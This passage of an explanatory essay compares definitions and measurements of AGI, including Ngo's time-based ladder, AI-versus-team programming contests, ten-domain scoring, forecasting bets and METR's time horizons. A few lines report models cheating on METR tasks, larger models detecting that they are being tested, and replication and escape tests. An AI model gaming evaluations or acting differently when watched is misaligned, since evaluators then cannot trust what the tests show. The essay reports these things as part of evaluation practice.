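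Some restatements weaken these quantifiers. *AI Safety 101* (2024), an early chapter of CeSIA's textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, calls a system a "one-second AGI" if it outperforms a human expert in one second on "a given cognitive task". By that wording, a chess engine is a one-second AGI, and also a one-hour AGI, since it beats grandmasters however long they think. CeSIA's later text avoids the problem by measuring breadth separately, and classes chess engines as narrow because they outperform all humans on only about 0.01% of cognitive tasks. AISafety.info keeps "most cognitive tasks" but changes "any group" to "a group", so a system could pass by beating one badly chosen group.

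### What the AI may use

Ngo doesn't specify how much inference compute the AI gets, including how many copies run and for how long. He suggests that a principled measure would be the fraction of the world's compute a task needs. But he expects this to matter little in most cases, because the hard part is being able to do a task at all, and a system that can do it will almost always need only a negligible fraction.

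He may be right about the fraction, but the amount of computation can still decide whether a system passes. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, tested a fairly small model on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. After specialised training, the model scored 291 points, below the 438.3 needed for a gold medal. It scored 468 when a program had it repeatedly generate, test and refine solutions. The model therefore reached gold-medal level only with the extra computation, even though both amounts were presumably tiny by world standards.

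A limit set as a fixed fraction of the world's compute would also shift over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year and that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year. If both trends continued, the same fraction would amount to 3.75 times as much compute after one year and more than 700 times as much after five. A system that failed at first could therefore pass later without improving. An absolute limit in FLOP or dollars would be better for a contract, though it would need to specify a date and a price.

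### Eight billion people or thirty thousand

Ngo says he typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. One commenter objected that eight billion people can't practically collaborate on a task. If they had to organise themselves from scratch, that might take most of the year, which would make the standard much lower than it sounds. If "working together" means perfect coordination, the standard is extremely high, but nobody can observe what such a group would achieve.

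Genewein and colleagues explicitly assume ideal coordination. They set the standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) at reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level humans working on a single problem for 10 years. Such a group is roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. They compare the ASI with the best result that a group recruited from the entire human population could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. The ASI also has to finish faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so a decade of human work should take it a year at most.

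The humans in this comparison have only the technology and culture of 2010. People become harder to outperform as their tools improve, and without a cut-off date they could, in the extreme case, build an ASI and have it do the task. Ngo gives no cut-off date, so his eight billion people could presumably use whatever AI they have, which would raise the standard with every new model.

If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, those people put in 300,000 person-years over 10 years. Ngo's group puts in 8 billion, about 27,000 times as much. Although that suggests his threshold is far harder to meet, it is easier for some tasks, because adding people can't always make up for having less time.

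Suppose a research problem has eight steps, each of which takes a year and depends on the result of the one before. Eight billion people working for a year would finish only the first step, while 30,000 people working for 10 years would finish all eight. But if the task were to analyse a billion documents, each taking one person a day, all of humanity could finish in a day, while 30,000 people working 250 days a year would get through only 75 million documents in a decade. A system could therefore beat either group and lose to the other, depending on how many tasks of each kind the test contained. Meeting one threshold doesn't guarantee meeting the other, even before allowing for the different technology and the required speed.

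Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI when adding a large group of humans to it would make virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this definition partly because people with powerful AI tools might be able to keep contributing for a long time, which would set the standard much higher.

### A real contest against groups

Direct comparisons between AI systems and groups of people are rare. One of the clearest took place at the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in Baku in September 2025, where 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Each team had three students sharing one workstation, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered AI systems with the same time limit, and an official judge assessed OpenAI's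 answers in parallel with the human entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems, and the next two teams solved 10 each, according to CPHOF, a website that records programming contests. OpenAI's system solved all 12. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), says that the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that it solved the hardest on its ninth attempt. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that Google's Gemini solved 10 problems, which would have put it second.

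On this one kind of task, OpenAI's system beat every group of three that took part, and Gemini beat all but one. Both would meet a definition that required a system to beat "most groups", but only OpenAI's would meet one that required it to beat "any group".

No student team solved Problem C, which asked for the best way to send liquid through a network of ducts. All 417 students' answers combined would therefore have solved only 11 problems, and OpenAI's system would still have won. Increasing n from 3 to 417 doesn't help if the teams work separately and none of them finds the key idea. The students might have found it if they had all worked together.

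The contest is still weak evidence about "any group of three humans", because teams of professionals couldn't enter. The AI systems also had very different resources from the human teams. Several Gemini agents proposed solutions, ran tests and revised their work based on all the attempts. OpenAI used two models that could run code but had no internet access, and one of them also chose the answers to submit. The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

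More recent victories have mostly been over individuals. OpenAI's system beat every human finalist in the AtCoder programming contest in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Ginsburg reports that a larger model, working under the contestants' rules on time, internet access and submissions, scored 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026, against 498.27 for the best student. These are comparisons with single people (n = 1), so they are weak evidence of how the systems would do against a good team.

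### Expertise that takes years to build

In the comments on Ngo's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that t counts only the time people spend on the task and leaves out their years of preparation. The physicist Ed Witten could give one-second answers to questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI of 2023, and a chess grandmaster with one second to look at the board would have crushed GPT-4. Byrnes had spent a month or two working on a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Afterwards he could immediately list the consequences of a design change that nobody had suggested before, but the important work had happened in the preceding weeks, when he built up concepts that were nowhere on the internet.

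He proposed that the human should start the task knowing only things that appear several times on the internet. He also liked measuring a task by how long it would take to train a bright recent graduate to do it, an idea adapted from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. For language models, he would replace the graduate with someone who had read the entire internet.

Ngo replied that his framework already covers the lidar case, because a month of new lidar research is a one-month task and so requires a one-month AGI. He considered it unfair to test only the questions that one expert has been studying, since GPT-4 would know many things about lidar that the expert doesn't. Byrnes answered that Witten could be asked to pose a question that no AI could answer and then answer it himself. Ngo responded that an AI could equally pose a question that no human could answer in one second.

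Ngo's reply seems adequate for t-AGI, which only has to beat most experts on most tasks, so one extraordinary physicist makes little difference. It works less well for (t,n)-AGI, because "any group" can include Witten. A (1 second, 1)-AGI would have to beat him at string theory, unless that were among the minority of tasks it is allowed to lose. Anyone using (t,n)-AGI therefore has to decide whether the humans may draw on a lifetime of preparation, and Ngo's wording suggests that they may.

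Byrnes and Ngo disagreed more deeply about whether tasks that take people the same time are about equally hard for AI. Byrnes thought that summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month but would soon be easy for AI, whereas a month of original lidar research would be "forever beyond" language models without new algorithms. Ngo accepted that AI wouldn't become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but said his framework implied that it would do so closer together than one would otherwise expect. He also thought AI would be able to write a passable summary much sooner than one better than an expert could produce in a month.

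Both positions now look partly wrong. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical results that AI had produced by 2026, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. These results make it hard to argue that AI will never do original research, at least in mathematics. But AI hasn't become capable of all long tasks at once either. Ngo had mentioned finishing a long video game and spending a month planning an event as things a graduate could do without training and AI couldn't. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of her own predictions as of August 2026, reports that Claude models had finished two Pokémon games and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but that organising a 100-guest wedding was still well beyond them.

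Another commenter objected that the ladder stops too early. It takes longer than a year to learn higher mathematics from scratch or to become a surgeon. An AI that could work in every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave work for people whenever new professions appeared. Ngo's one-month examples include becoming proficient in new fields, but medical training takes much longer than a month. A larger t would help only if the test made the humans learn something. An expert surgeon given 10 years to perform an operation has already done the learning, so the test would need a field in which everyone starts as a beginner.

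### Splitting long projects into short ones

Ngo's time thresholds stop at one year because he thinks people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that don't require the full context. He gives the example of proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took Andrew Wiles about seven years.

*AI Safety 101* asks whether shorter projects could also be split among copies of a system. If enough one-second AGIs could together do the work of a one-minute AGI, and enough of those could do the work of a one-hour AGI, t would measure little more than how many copies someone could afford to run. Ngo's position requires that splitting works well for projects longer than a year and much less well for shorter ones. This could be true, because someone has to divide the project, notice when two parts don't fit and change the plan, and a system that can manage a year of work may be good enough at this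 to handle almost any longer project. But this is an assumption about projects, and the change may not happen at one year.

Suppose a year's work is split into 250 one-day parts and a system gets each part right 99% of the time. If every part has to be right and nobody checks them, the project succeeds only about 8% of the time (0.99^250 ≈ 0.08). If a checker catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the success rate rises to about 78%. A one-day AGI can therefore do year-long projects when mistakes are easy to find, even if it doesn't understand the project as a whole.

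Software projects are often easy to divide. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The old code shows what each new part should do, and tests can reveal many of the mistakes. A wedding is harder to divide, because the choice of venue affects the date, the guest list and the catering, and the planner may discover a mistake only when the guests arrive. Whether a project splits well seems to depend much more on how its parts affect each other and how early mistakes can be found than on its length.

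### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo published a list of things that he thought neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025. He based them mostly on intuition, informed by the framework. They turned out as follows:

- Human-level situational awareness, which includes a model's understanding that it is a neural network and how its actions affect the world: unclear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting that they were being tested, but this is only one part of it.
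- Writing better real-world plans than any human, for instance averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey: unclear. A fair test would need companies to carry out both sets of plans.
- Doing better than most peer reviewers: right, at least for one reviewer at a time.
- Designing, coding and distributing whole apps autonomously, except the most complex: probably right for simple apps, though it depends on how much human help "autonomously" allows.
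- Beating any human on any computer task that a typical office worker can do in 10 minutes: wrong, given the trouble with counting objects that Bengio and colleagues still found in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* also notes that computer-using agents struggled to find widespread use in 2025.
- Writing award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books: unclear, because the answer depends heavily on the prize and the publisher.
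- Generating coherent five-minute films: probably wrong. Planned Obsolescence found no clear example of even a four-minute film with a coherent plot made from a one-paragraph prompt by August 2026, though Ngo didn't say that one prompt had to be enough.
- Passing the tests of autonomous replication that the Alignment Research Center had used on GPT-4, but without being able to escape from secure servers: unclear, since good results on newer tests wouldn't show that a model had passed that version.
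- 5% of American adults reporting several romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot, and 1% a strong emotional attachment: unclear without a representative survey that asks about both.
- Clear examples of AIs cooperating on a complex task without any training for it: unclear. Gemini's agents built on one another's attempts at the ICPC, but Google DeepMind had set them up to do so.

He also named four things at which the best humans would still be better:

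- Writing novels: probably right. Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' writing as poor in August 2026.
- Reliably pursuing a plan over several days: probably right for 2025, given how far AI still was from organising a wedding the following summer.
- Producing scientific breakthroughs, although neural networks would have proved at least one new theorem: right for 2025, but out of date within months. *2025 in AI predictions* records that no AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that year, while Genewein and colleagues cite faster methods of matrix multiplication that AI had found by then.
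- Typical manual labour: right.

The prediction about peer review has the best evidence. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge whether 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, significant and well supported. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Two other AI reviewers were about level with the top-rated human. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews contained nearly nine on average, so leaving out weaker points may have raised the AI reviewers' scores.

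*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a large trial at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The researchers added an AI review to each of 22,977 submissions and surveyed authors and reviewers. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, especially for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors.

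An AI that beats most individual human reviewers could still lose to a panel of three. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. A second human reviewer therefore adds many more new points than a second AI reviewer does, so running more copies of the AI might not help much.

*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it checked had overestimated progress by 2025, and Ngo's likely misses were also overestimates. His claim about 10-minute computer tasks was especially easy to refute because it covered "any human" and "any computer task", so failure on a single easy task was enough. AI also became good at reviewing scientific papers, one of Ngo's one-day tasks, before it became good at counting the objects in a picture, which takes a person seconds. This order doesn't fit the ladder well. To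 find out whether a system can do short tasks, a tester has to test them, even if the system already does well on long ones.

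## Choosing the tasks and the pass mark

A system might review scientific papers better than most scientists but miscount the objects in a picture. Whether it counts as an AGI depends on which tasks are in the test and how many of them it may fail. Ngo requires success at "most cognitive tasks", which could mean 51% or 95%, and nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks to calculate the percentage from.

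### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues tried to be more exact by rating a system's performance separately from its generality. They use five levels of performance, plus a level 0 for software without AI:

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
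| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None |

To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed. Its level is the one it reaches on most of these tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be Superhuman at chess.

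In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that the 2025 update of their paper kept this rating. The ratings are the researchers' own estimates, because no benchmark yet exists that could settle the question.

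"Competent" is a much higher standard than it sounds, because the comparison is always with people who have the relevant skill. A typical lawyer is at the 50th percentile for legal work but would do far worse than typical accountants, translators and programmers at their jobs, so no human would qualify as a Competent AGI. That is an odd meaning for "human-level", but it is reasonable if the question is whether a system could replace specialists. Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random.

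A separate scale covers autonomy, which depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 the AI leads and a person gives feedback, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people don't have to use them. An Exceptional AGI that only summarised documents on request would still be a consultant. Morris and colleagues associate consultants with risks such as over-trust, and autonomous agents with misalignment and concentration of power. A safety rule may therefore need to specify a level on both scales.

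### Counting the tasks

Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open which tasks to include and how many a system has to pass. They suggest two very different pass marks. They write that passing "the majority" of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but also that they expect the requirement to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%.

CeSIA expresses the two scales as "beats x% of skilled adults on y% of cognitive tasks". It estimates that GPT-4 beats roughly 50% of skilled adults on perhaps 15–20% of tasks, but gives no measurement for either number.

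Measuring x is possible but laborious, because a tester needs a sample of skilled people for every task. Kim and colleagues needed 45 scientists to judge the reviews in their study of peer review alone. It is much less clear whether anyone could measure y, which requires listing every cognitive task and deciding where one ends and the next begins. For example, a system that writes well but can't draw passes 50% of the tasks if the list contains only writing and drawing, but 75% if the list splits writing into letters, reports and speeches.

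O*NET, a job database run for the US government, offers a ready-made list of the tasks in each occupation. Anthropic has matched millions of conversations with Claude to these tasks, but the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, notes that this work covered only chats and did not aim to compare AI with the full range of human abilities used at work. The matching shows what people use Claude for, not how many tasks Claude does better than they do. A list of job tasks also leaves out tasks such as following the plot of a film. A tester could measure y for O*NET or any other named list, but "30% of cognitive tasks" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the list.

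### Ten domains from intelligence testing

Psychologists have spent a century sorting mental abilities into categories, and using those categories makes the list much shorter. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its categories from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together, on the assumption that such tests draw on a common ability.

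The definition has ten domains, each worth 10 points:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
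| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft shown yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer factual questions without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
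| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has its own subdivisions. Long-term memory storage, for example, gives 4 points for linking pieces of information, such as applying a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. Hendrycks and colleagues don't provide a fixed set of questions. They describe the tasks, give examples, and leave people to test a system with the best material available and grade it themselves. They also recommend rewording questions to catch memorised answers. Both choices make it harder for a company to train its model on the test, but two careful graders could easily reach different totals.

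Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Users can partly compensate by putting everything relevant into the context window, the material a model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that relying on the context window is expensive and fails when a task involves weeks of accumulated information. They object similarly to using web search as a substitute for reliable recall.

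A definition may not need to exclude workarounds. If an agent's harness lets it keep notes and read them the next morning, it can summarise yesterday's draft, and the user has little reason to care where the memory is stored. A fair test would check whether the agent can still use its notes after a month.

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% may badly understate what newer systems can do.

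A score of 100% means AGI. Most well-educated adults would presumably fall short, since many graduates can't do calculus or reproduce a rhythm. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. They acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. Doubling the weight of memory storage and shrinking the others in proportion would lower GPT-5's score to 51%, while doing the same for mathematics would raise it to 62%.

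### How the average decides the verdict

Adding up ten equally weighted scores is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% while remembering nothing new, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes stricter averages. They all belong to one family:

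M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of domains, s₁ to s_n are the scores, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean of the scores, which is the nth root of their product. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

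Three invented profiles show how much this matters:

| Profile | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| All ten domains at 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With a pass mark of 75%, the first system passes only by the arithmetic mean, and the second passes by both the arithmetic and geometric means. The third system fails by all four measures. It ranks last by the arithmetic mean but first by the harmonic mean.

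Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because the weakest part of a complex system can limit the whole. The argument is convincing for a job that needs all the abilities at once. A personal assistant that forgets every instruction overnight does the job badly even if it is excellent at calculus. But a blind mathematician would score zero for visual processing, and it would be absurd to conclude that she has no general intelligence. The stricter averages make sense only if every domain is indispensable, and it isn't obvious that all ten are.

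They are also unreliable when a score is at or near zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0%, because one of its scores is zero. Fourati reports 16%, having replaced the zero with one millionth of full marks. Replacing it with one billionth would have given about 8%. Fourati's preferred measure averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, and gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, the second of Chollet's puzzle tests, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the measure, since there is no reason to expect percentages on two such different tests to match.

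If a new version of GPT-5 scored 30% for memory storage and was otherwise unchanged, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60% and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%. The choice of average therefore determines whether this change counts as a minor improvement or as more than half of the progress towards AGI.

The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because each average is 100% only if every score is 100%. It does matter for lower pass marks and for claims about progress. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article about the same definition, describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI", which is true of the arithmetic mean but not of the geometric or harmonic mean. Being halfway by the arithmetic mean also doesn't mean that half the work or time remains.

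### A profile instead of a score

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and that different cognitive abilities can be in tension. Someone who agrees with her has little reason to combine scores for different abilities into a total.

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), leaves it out and divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

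Testing a system has three stages:

1. The testers give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and they should vary in format and difficulty. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
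3. The testers work out what percentage of these people the system beats in each faculty. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

This standard is very different from the one in Levels of AGI because it compares systems with a different group of people, although Morris and Legg worked on both. A system that answers legal questions better than half of all adults with a secondary education may still be far worse than a typical lawyer.

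Burnell and colleagues don't name a pass mark for AGI, but they say that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This in effect applies the minimum rule across the ten faculties. Scoring above the human median in all ten is a higher standard than a typical person meets. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it (0.5^10). People who are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others, so the true share is certainly higher, but probably well below half.

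Averaging causes the same problem within each faculty. Perception includes both sight and hearing, and if testers averaged the tasks, a system that heard nothing could still score above the median by seeing very well. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model of ability and task difficulty might do better than a plain average. They also want testers to report the uncertainty of each score, because a system may give very different answers to the same question on different attempts.

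The framework has not yet produced results for real systems. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and say that good tests are especially lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly announced a public competition to build the tests (*Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026). Even with a complete profile, an employer couldn't tell whether a system could do a particular job, because the link between the faculties and real work is still largely untested. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual work.

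### Lists with a pass mark

Forecasters need a definition that will eventually give a yes or no answer, so they tend to list a few tasks and specify how many the system must pass.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, has two such questions. One is about when a "weakly general" AI will appear, and it requires a single system to pass four tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of them as met by February 2026. These were a short Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and a good result on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which left only a classic Atari game. Mollick credited the three passes to three different models, though newer models could probably manage all three. In July 2026 the question was still open, and forecasters expected an answer in September 2027. AI had already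 finished longer games than the Atari one, so the delay may only mean that nobody had run the test under the required conditions.

The other question is stricter. As reproduced by the prediction market Manifold, it requires "a single unified software system" that can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car and score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam and 90% on average. The exam rule is a sensible compromise between judging by the mean and judging by the minimum, because a system can still pass with a mediocre score in one subject if the score isn't very low.

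In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the stricter question was November 2030, more than three years after the forecast for the weaker one. The forecast date for "general" AI therefore depended on which list of tasks the question used. By November 2026, the stricter forecast had moved to April 2030.

The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, chose a more forgiving rule for a bet they made in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by that date:

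- Four are things one might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and picking up a new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

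The definition excludes physical tasks. A panel of judges decides whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of effort. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, which avoids the problem with the Atari game. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

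If the tasks are independent and a system has probability p of passing each one, its chance of passing at least eight is

P = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of passing exactly eight, nine and ten. The rule makes a large difference:

| Chance of passing each task | At least 8 of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 3% |
| 80% | 68% | 11% |
| 90% | 93% | 35% |
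| 95% | 99% | 60% |

If the ten tasks were independent, a system with a 90% chance of passing each one would probably pass under Marcus and Brundage's rule and probably fail if it had to pass all ten. Real tasks are correlated, since a system that invents facts will have trouble with both obituaries and legal briefs. This correlation makes the choice of rule less important. In the extreme case, where the system passes or fails all the tasks together, it has a 90% chance of passing under either rule.

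The tasks also differ in difficulty. A system that completes the other seven still needs at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks to reach eight. Very few people could do any of these three, so the bet requires more than ordinary human ability, even though its rule is forgiving. The Nobel task, a discovery, may be the most likely of the three, given what AI has done in mathematics. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts.

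After criticism from a mathematician, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the proof task to 20 suitable papers from different areas, and the system has to translate all of them correctly. A system that translates 95% of such papers correctly would pass only about 36% of the time.

### Fixing the tasks before the test

All these definitions depend on somebody's choice of tasks, just as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence depends on the choice of a programming language. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable. In this account, "A is an AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "the town is 20 miles away" without a starting point. To complete it, one has to specify four things:

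- T, the set of possible tasks
- μ, how likely each task is to come up in the test
- Π, how to score performance on a task
- B, the system's budget of computation, memory, time, practice and tools

The system's generality is then its expected score on a task drawn at random according to μ. A system that scores 100% on office work and 0% on organising events has a generality of 95% if 95% of the tasks are office work. If only half of them are, its generality is 50%, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

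Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. The argument relies on "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which performance suddenly drops. A slight change in the distribution could bring these tasks into the test. How serious this is depends on what "small" means. If a tester replaces 2% of the tasks, the average score can fall by at most two percentage points, so a system more than two points above the pass mark will still pass. But if the tester slightly rewords every question, a brittle system could fail all of them. That is a good reason to test reworded questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and to set aside a claim that rests on a narrow pass.

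Majumdar also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. This matters less in practice, because a regulator or court needs only reasonable confidence about one particular system.

The practical answer to the relativity argument is to fix the tasks, their weights, the budget and the pass mark before anyone tests the system. Otherwise a developer can choose tasks its model passes, and a sceptic can keep adding ones it fails. But developers will train on a fixed list if they can. Morris and colleagues therefore want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to, but in a contract worth billions this would let one side change the test after signing.

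As a compromise, the parties could fix the method of choosing tasks in advance and draw the tasks only after the developer has finished the system. They could agree on a large pool, such as all the non-physical tasks in a dated edition of O*NET, and have an outsider pick 200 at random. If the system passed 180, its success rate across the pool would probably be between 86% and 94%. That would clearly meet a pass mark of 80%, but if the pass mark were 90%, the parties would need a larger sample or a rule, written in advance, for close results.

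## Measuring how long a task a system can complete

Ngo used his own judgement to place AI systems on his scale of times. The closest thing to a measurement of t is the "time horizon", which METR, a research nonprofit, introduced in March 2025. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours.

Like Ngo, METR measures a task's length only by how long it takes humans. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's web page of latest results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

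### From tasks to a curve

METR's procedure has six steps:

1. Build the tasks. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228, which take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. Of these, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, 66 are very short, and five are machine-learning problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Each task has full instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. A long task must also hang together. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, but debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, can be a genuinely long task.
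2. Time human experts. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). Failed attempts don't count.
3. Set up the agent. Staff try the model on a small separate set of tasks, choose a harness that suits it, and fix any failures that have nothing to do with its ability.
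4. Run it. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can generate.
5. Check for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people also look for them by hand, and several reviewers check the flagged runs. METR normally counts a cheat as a failure.
6. Fit a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task, and read off the length at which it crosses 50% or 80%.

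The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where:

- p is the chance that the system succeeds.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the system's 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t = h.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the standard formula from psychological testing, with the logarithm of the time a human takes as the measure of difficulty. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the system's results. It gives less weight to each task in a family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

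Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

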